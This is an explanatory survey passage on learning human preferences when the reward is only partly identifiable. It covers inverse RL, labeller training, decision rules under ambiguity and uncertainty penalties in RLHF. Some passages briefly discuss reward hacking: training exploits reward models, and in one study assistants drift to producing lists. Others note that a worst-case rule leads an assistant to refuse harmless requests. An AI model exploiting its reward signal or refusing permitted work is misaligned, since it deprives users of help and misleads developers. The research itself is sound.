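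Researchers can learn a person's preferences from fewer observations if they choose the environments well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an observer who can set up any environment needs only a small number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. In practice, observers must use the environments they have. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case, in which the observer watches an expert in each available environment and then returns to those that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In tests, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

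All of this assumes that the person wants the same things everywhere. If the driver is on holiday in the second city and in no hurry, combining the two equations gives rewards that are wrong for both cities. The observer must also know how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what a person does in every situation, so new environments can't rule out their greedy or reversed explanations. Observing the person in more environments helps to identify the rewards once the observer has assumed how the person chooses, but it doesn't justify that assumption.

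### Training people to answer as the method assumes

A developer can teach people to choose in the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a better model of how they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people how many points each event in the game was worth and then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. Some changes to the procedure encouraged people to compare the total points on each route, and others encouraged them to compare regret, which is how far a route falls short of the best decisions.

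| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each route | Total points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people the rule | Total points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule in one game and test it in another | Total points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
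| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Total points | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers worked well, but a developer can do that only if they already know the true reward. Teaching and rewording the question are practical, though these groups were small. To encourage people to compare total points, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage them to compare regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage one rule shifted answers significantly towards a different one.

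People who learned to compare total points followed that rule more closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule's identification problems, since even perfect answers under it can fail to determine the best policy. Raters' agreement with the model is therefore not enough, and the model's questions must also be informative. The researchers suggest collecting answers under both rules, because comparing results shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

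Training labellers may change what they want, or replace it with what the developer wants. The researchers could rule this out in the delivery game because they had set the points themselves, but nobody can check a labeller's answers about grief or politics against a known reward. Teaching her to judge "better decision-making" may help her express her own values more clearly, or it may teach her the developer's idea of a good decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system, and conclude that feedback is more like a survey response than a direct observation of a stable preference.

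Training two groups to use different rules would partly test for such effects. If training affects only how people express their preferences, the rewards inferred from the two groups should agree wherever both sets of answers identify them. If the rewards conflict, either at least one kind of training has changed more than how people express their preferences, or people aren't following the rules they learned.

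### Telling an assistant or showing it

Someone who uses an AI assistant can also describe what she wants. Her description could cover choices she has never made, such as whether to accept a very long layover for a cheap flight, but only if she thinks to mention them. Ellis and Huang compared what people's choices and descriptions reveal. Each of their 267 subjects made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on her behalf, with her earlier choices in view. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted her choices in 13 new but similar problems. Subjects had reason to take care over both tasks because the agent's choices could determine their bonus.

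| What the AI received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match a person's written instructions if the choices came from the harder problems or from problems designed to reveal violations of expected utility theory. The easy problems revealed less because most people answer them alike. The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so text can convey this information, but people find it hard to put into writing. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546.

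The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically significant but small. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People were poor judges of which would work better for them. Among people without a tie, 56% handed the decision to the better agent, which isn't significantly different from guessing.

Ellis and Huang measure success by how well the AI predicts later choices, which is not the same as identifying what is good for the person. Suppose Jill writes "take the option with the higher average payment" but then avoids risk in both rounds. An agent that copies her choices will score higher than one that follows her instructions. That agent also serves her better if her caution expresses what she cares about, but her instructions may be the better guide if her caution is a habit she would like to overcome. The experiment gives some reason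 to take this second possibility seriously, because instructions were least accurate, relative to earlier choices, for the people who most often violated expected utility theory. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices diverge.

An assistant that has both kinds of information must still decide which to follow. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Assistants trained by different companies can therefore make different decisions for a person from the same evidence about her.

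### What an assistant's own choices reveal

Once an assistant acts for someone, its choices become another source of data. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks what an observer can learn from them. In this model, the assistant follows its principal's utility function $u$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows a utility function $v$ of its own. Either way, it picks each option with a probability proportional to the option's utility. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of utility as the reward. Write $U$ and $V$ for the totals of the two utilities over all the options on a menu. The probability that the assistant picks option $x$ is then

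$$P(x) = \frac{\alpha\,u(x)}{U} + \frac{(1 - \alpha)\,v(x)}{V}.$$

We can apply one of Suleymanov's numerical examples to an assistant that books hotels for Jill and follows her preferences three quarters of the time.

| | Hotel 1 | Hotel 2 | Hotel 3 | Hotel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill's utility | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| The assistant's utility | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When only hotels 1 and 4 have rooms, the assistant picks hotel 4 with a probability of ¾ × 5/6 + ¼ × 1/6, or two thirds, so it is twice as likely to pick hotel 4 as hotel 1. This ratio rises to 2.26 if hotel 2 also has rooms, and falls to 1.76 if hotel 3 does instead. With a single utility function, the ratio would stay the same whatever else was available, so the changes show that the choices come from two. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, and apart from exceptional cases, an observer who knows the choice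 probabilities for every set of available options can work out both utility functions.

But the observer can't tell which function belongs to whom. If Jill had the utilities in the second row, the assistant had those in the first, and the assistant followed her only a quarter of the time, every choice probability would stay the same. The observer would learn that Jill and the assistant want nearly opposite things, but not whether Jill's best hotel is number 4 or number 1. An observer who guessed wrong and corrected the assistant would make it choose Jill's worst hotel.

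The observer could tell which row is Jill's by assuming that the assistant follows her more than half the time, but whether it does is often what the observer wants to find out. Watching Jill choose for herself is safer. If she picks hotel 4 over hotel 1 five times in six, the first row must be hers. Suleymanov shows that when an observer sees both Jill's choices and the assistant's, the data determine both utility functions and how often the assistant defers to her, as long as its choices differ from hers. This result requires that both choose in the way the model assumes and that the assistant defers equally often on every menu.

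If the assistant's choices match Jill's exactly, the observer can't tell whether it shares her preferences or has different ones and always defers to her. But if it became slightly less likely to defer, an assistant that shares her preferences would still choose as she does, while one with different preferences would start to choose hotels she likes less.

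## Choosing when the ranking has gaps

An assistant often has to act while several utility functions still fit everything its developer knows. Suppose Jill asks her assistant to book a weekend away, and her past choices fit two utility functions, $U_1$ and $U_2$.

| Option | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, a mountain cabin | 10 | 3 |
| B, a seaside flat | 5 | 4 |
| C, an airport hotel | 4 | 2 |

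The assistant can discard C because A and B are both better under either function. This step only requires comparing numbers within a column, so the scale of each function doesn't matter. Chambers and Echenique's empirical domination is based on the same reasoning.

If the assistant also knows how Jill would choose between gambles under each function, it can discard a few more options. Suppose option D is worth 6 under $U_1$ and 3.2 under $U_2$. Neither A nor B is better than D under both functions. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 7.5 under $U_1$ and 3.5 under $U_2$ on average, which is better than D under both, so the assistant can discard D.

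This kind of reasoning can sometimes settle a decision. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies income tax when an AI agent chooses how much people work. Tax records don't show whether the agent makes people work more or less than they would like, so the same change in income could mean a gain or a loss in welfare. If a government can bound this mismatch, it can also bound the welfare effect of a small tax reform. If the whole range is above zero, the reform improves welfare even though its exact effect is unknown.

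Jill's case is harder. A is better under $U_1$ and B is better under $U_2$, so the assistant needs some other way to choose.

### Rules that depend on the scale

The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The regret rule picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best option, across the utility functions, is smallest. A third rule picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by a prior, which gives each function a probability. The table applies all three rules to A and B, with equal probabilities for the average, and then does the same with two other versions of $U_2$.

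| Version of $U_2$ | Scores of A | Scores of B | Worst case | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 3 | 5, 4 | B (4 against 3) | A (1 against 5) | A (6.5 against 4.5) |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10, 30 | 5, 40 | A (10 against 5) | B (5 against 10) | B (22.5 against 20) |
| With 10 added | 10, 13 | 5, 14 | A (10 against 5) | A (1 against 5) | A (11.5 against 9.5) |

Multiplying $U_2$ by 10 reverses all three answers. But the new function ranks the options the same way and implies the same choices between gambles, so no choice Jill makes could show which version to use.

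Adding 10 to $U_2$ reverses the choice only under the worst-case rule, which requires the two functions to share both a unit and a zero. Regret and averages depend on differences in utility, so they require only a common unit.

Changing the prior has the same effect as changing the scale. With the original numbers, averaging favours A if $U_1$ has a probability above one sixth. After the multiplication, $U_1$ needs a probability above two thirds. A developer who considers the two functions equally likely therefore still has to set their relative scale before averaging can determine the choice.

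One could try to create a common scale by scoring the worst option 0 and the best 1 under each function. With only A and B, every rule produces a tie. Adding an option worth 0 under both original functions breaks the tie in favour of A. If the extra option is instead worth −45 under $U_1$ and 2 under $U_2$, all three rules favour B. In both cases the extra option determines the result, even though nobody would choose it because it is worse than A and B under either function.

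Some kinds of data supply a common unit. For example, if both functions are rewards in a Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of Jill's mistakes fixes their unit, provided that her noise is the same everywhere. But her comparisons still leave an unknown constant on each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes the minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless, for the reason in the table's last row. They address this by training each reward model so that the two scores in a pair add up to roughly zero, which sets a common zero by convention but doesn't help if the models' units differ.

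### Lazzati and Metelli's robust approach

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the worst-case idea into a general method with two inputs. One is the feedback, which can combine demonstrations, comparisons and other statements about the true reward. Each piece of feedback becomes a constraint, and the reward functions that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$. The other input is what the developer wants to do with the reward. This consists of a set of possible outputs $x$ and a loss $L(r, x)$, which measures how bad the output would be if $r$ were the true reward. The method chooses

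$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

When the output is a policy, the loss is the policy's regret, so this is the regret rule applied to the whole feasible set. Most existing algorithms instead pick an arbitrary function from that set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much harm that could do.

The method also measures how much the remaining ambiguity matters. Skalse and colleagues' test says only whether all the functions that fit lead to the same output. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, one function gives two actions rewards of 1 and 0, while the other gives them 1 − Δ and 1. The best action differs, so the ambiguity fails the test. But if Δ is 0.1, always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Taking it ten times in eleven and the second action otherwise reduces this to 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest an even split, but that would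 lose 0.5 under the first function.)

No single algorithm solves every problem of this form. Rob-ReL handles the case of estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. Among the feasible reward functions, the smallest difference is $m$ and the largest is $M$. The safest estimate is the midpoint, $(M + m)/2$, because any other number is further from one of the ends. Its error is at most $(M - m)/2$. To find each end, Rob-ReL repeatedly adjusts a reward function to push the difference down or up, while increasing the penalty on any constraint that the function breaks. Because the problem is convex, the search can get as close to each end as the developer needs.

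Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the unavoidable worst case by at most a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. The amount of data they prove is sufficient grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set and that some reward function satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

In one simulation, a person values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The objects lie along a three-lane road, and the algorithm must estimate how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by up to 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary function in the feasible set could be off by up to 1.64.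 The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy she prefers. A developer who sees this can collect more feedback before relying on the estimate.

Rob-ReL gets its common scale from the assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1. This is a substantial claim about what people value, because it limits how much worse one step can be than another. In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli explain that some such limit is necessary when an assistant learns from demonstrations and then works in a new environment, because without one every policy's worst-case loss would be infinite. They add that it isn't clear what bias a particular limit introduces.

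### Averaging without a neutral prior

The same paper argues for averaging as a compromise between trusting one arbitrary function and preparing for the worst. Averaging is also easier to compute, because minimising average regret is the same as maximising the average reward function. For Jill's weekend, the assistant could plan with a single function that gives A 6.5 and B 4.5.

Choosing a prior is difficult when the developer has no information about which functions are more likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even a prior that spreads probability evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. Suppose an assistant can stop now, or continue and then choose between two further actions. If we draw the rewards for all four actions evenly from that range, continuing is the better choice 64% of the time, because the assistant can pick the higher of two rewards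 at the second step.

Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that give every policy equal weight. For a person who always acts optimally, the average reward function then gives 1 to the action she took and 0 to the others in every situation where the developer has observed her. This is the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, which implies that she never makes a mistake.

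An assistant that plans with this function copies her wherever it can. In one test, Lazzati and Metelli made each movement command in a grid world send the agent the opposite way, and the agent still tried to repeat the expert's commands. Repeating them makes sense if she cared about the commands themselves, but not if she cared about where they took her.

### Penalising uncertainty in training

Developers can also build caution into training by lowering the reward of replies whose scores are uncertain. They often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same preferences. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining the scores are cases of one formula:

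$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ensemble, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a reply at 3 and the other two score it at −1. All ten score a second reply at 2.

| $\beta$ | First reply, exact formula | First reply, normal approximation | Higher-scoring reply (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
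| Very large | 2.20 | 2.20 | First |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 | First |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | Second |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 | Second |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | Falls without limit | Second |

The formula gives the average score at one extreme and the lowest score at the other. The approximation, $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, subtracts a multiple of the variance $\sigma^2$ from the average $\mu$, and is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues recommend it for small ensembles, where a single low score can distort the exact formula. But it can give a reply a score of −2.92 even when no reward model scored it below −1.

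Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of the formula with the signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises the score. In that version, the first reply would get 2.78 with $\beta$ at 1. The argument for a penalty is that training tends to find replies the reward model overrates, and the scores of those replies are often the least reliable.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a penalty of this kind with a single reward model that gives each reply an average score and a spread. They treated a reply as uncertain if its range of likely scores overlapped heavily with those of other replies. At its best, an assistant trained with the penalty beat GPT-4o's replies 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for a standard reward model and 50.3% for the lowest score from an ensemble of five. With the penalty,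 the assistant also improved for longer, peaking after 960 training steps instead of 640. Another AI system judged the replies, so the win rates reflect that system's preferences.

When the penalty was made five times as large, the assistant failed to learn a stable strategy. But a moderate penalty did not make the assistant overly cautious. In the paper's examples, the assistant trained with the penalty answered harmless requests that the one with standard training refused.

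Penalties for uncertainty can also discourage good replies, depending on what counts as uncertainty. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when reward models disagree or when people's ratings vary. A reply that some people love and others dislike would lose reward even if the developer knew everyone's preferences exactly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a penalty for replies unlike those the assistant typically writes, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) interprets its penalty in a similar way. Such penalties protect against strange replies that exploit the reward model, but they may also reduce the reward for unusually good replies.

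### Keeping the status quo

An assistant could also keep the current arrangement unless an alternative is better under every function that fits. Whether Jill has already booked the seaside flat or the cabin, it leaves the booking alone. This rule doesn't require a common scale, since it uses only the rankings within each function. However, the result depends on the starting point, which may be bad. If someone with a changing mole hasn't seen a doctor, the assistant would stick with waiting even if only one fitting function ranked it above seeing a doctor.

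In training, the starting model serves as the status quo. The usual penalty for moving away from it is equally strong for every reply. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the penalty by the variance of the reply's reward, so the assistant stays closest to its starting behaviour where the reward is least certain. In their simulation with three replies, this cut the share of policies that did worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

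They then trained small and medium-sized language models in seven combinations of model and reward source, with 80 policies per method in each. For GPT-2, the share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. It fell in the other six combinations too, though in two of them only from 29% to 24%. Average reward didn't change significantly, so the added safety seems to have sacrificed little reward. But in those six combinations, an AI judge gave a range of scores for each reply and the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint, so the true reward was always inside the range that the method allowed for.

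### Asking

Jill's assistant could ask her whether she prefers the cabin or the flat. If she knows and answers accurately, it can book A under $U_1$ and B under $U_2$. But answering takes time and attention, so suppose the interruption lowers her utility by 0.6 under either function.

| | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Lowest score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | **6.5** |
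| Book B | 5 | 4 | **4** | 5 | 4.5 |
| Ask first | 9.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | **0.6** | 6.4 |

The three rules now give different answers, with the best result under each in bold. Asking is best under the regret rule, booking the cabin under averaging, and booking the flat under the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule would not favour asking however little of Jill's time it took, because the rule means choosing as if $U_2$ were right. If $U_2$ is right, the flat is already the best choice and the question only wastes her time. This rule can therefore lead an assistant to act without checking, even though it sounds cautious.

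These comparisons again assume a common scale, which must now also include the burden of asking for feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case loss is still a useful guide because it measures how much could go wrong if the developer stopped collecting feedback. They recommend collecting more if that loss is too large, and accepting a weaker guarantee if no more is available.

Asking Jill works well when the decision is important and she can easily compare the options. It works poorly when an agent makes hundreds of small choices for a trip, because answering every question could take her longer than booking the trip herself. Asking also won't fill the gap in her ranking if she has no settled preference or if her values are incommensurable, though the decision may still be hers to make.

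### Which functions to include

All of these methods depend on which utility functions the developer treats as possible. Suppose we add a third function, $U_3$, which gives the cabin −100 and the flat 4, because Jill might have a severe fear of heights. The worst-case and regret rules then both choose the flat, however unlikely the fear is. Averaging is less sensitive, but it requires the developer to assign each function a probability. If $U_3$ gets 1% and the other two share the rest equally, the cabin still has the higher average, 5.4 to 4.5.

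Admitting every conceivable function would leave the assistant with no basis for choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations also fit a person's behaviour, and if the developer includes them, the assistant can no longer safely discard even the airport hotel. If the assistant can always decline a request, the worst-case rule would also give it a strong reason to do so. For example, if a reply is worth 10 under nine functions and −1 under a tenth, and refusing is worth 0 under all ten, an assistant following the rule would refuse.

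Some evidence suggests that extreme caution performs poorly in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models in several ways. The plain average usually matched or nearly matched the best method, while using the lowest score did worse overall. Hahami and colleagues explain such results by arguing that using the minimum discards everything the other reward models contribute.

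Leaving out the true function is more dangerous because the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake. If $U_3$ is right but the developer has excluded it, the regret rule still recommends the cabin and gives Jill's maximum loss as 1, when she would actually lose 104. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee fails in the same way if the true reward is outside the feasible set.

Ensembles are especially vulnerable to this, because reward models trained on the same labels often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with an ensemble of reward models built from separately pretrained language models, which made them more varied than usual. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so the labels were little evidence that people preferred lists. After training, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. All the reward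 models gave lists higher scores, so penalising disagreement among them would not have helped.
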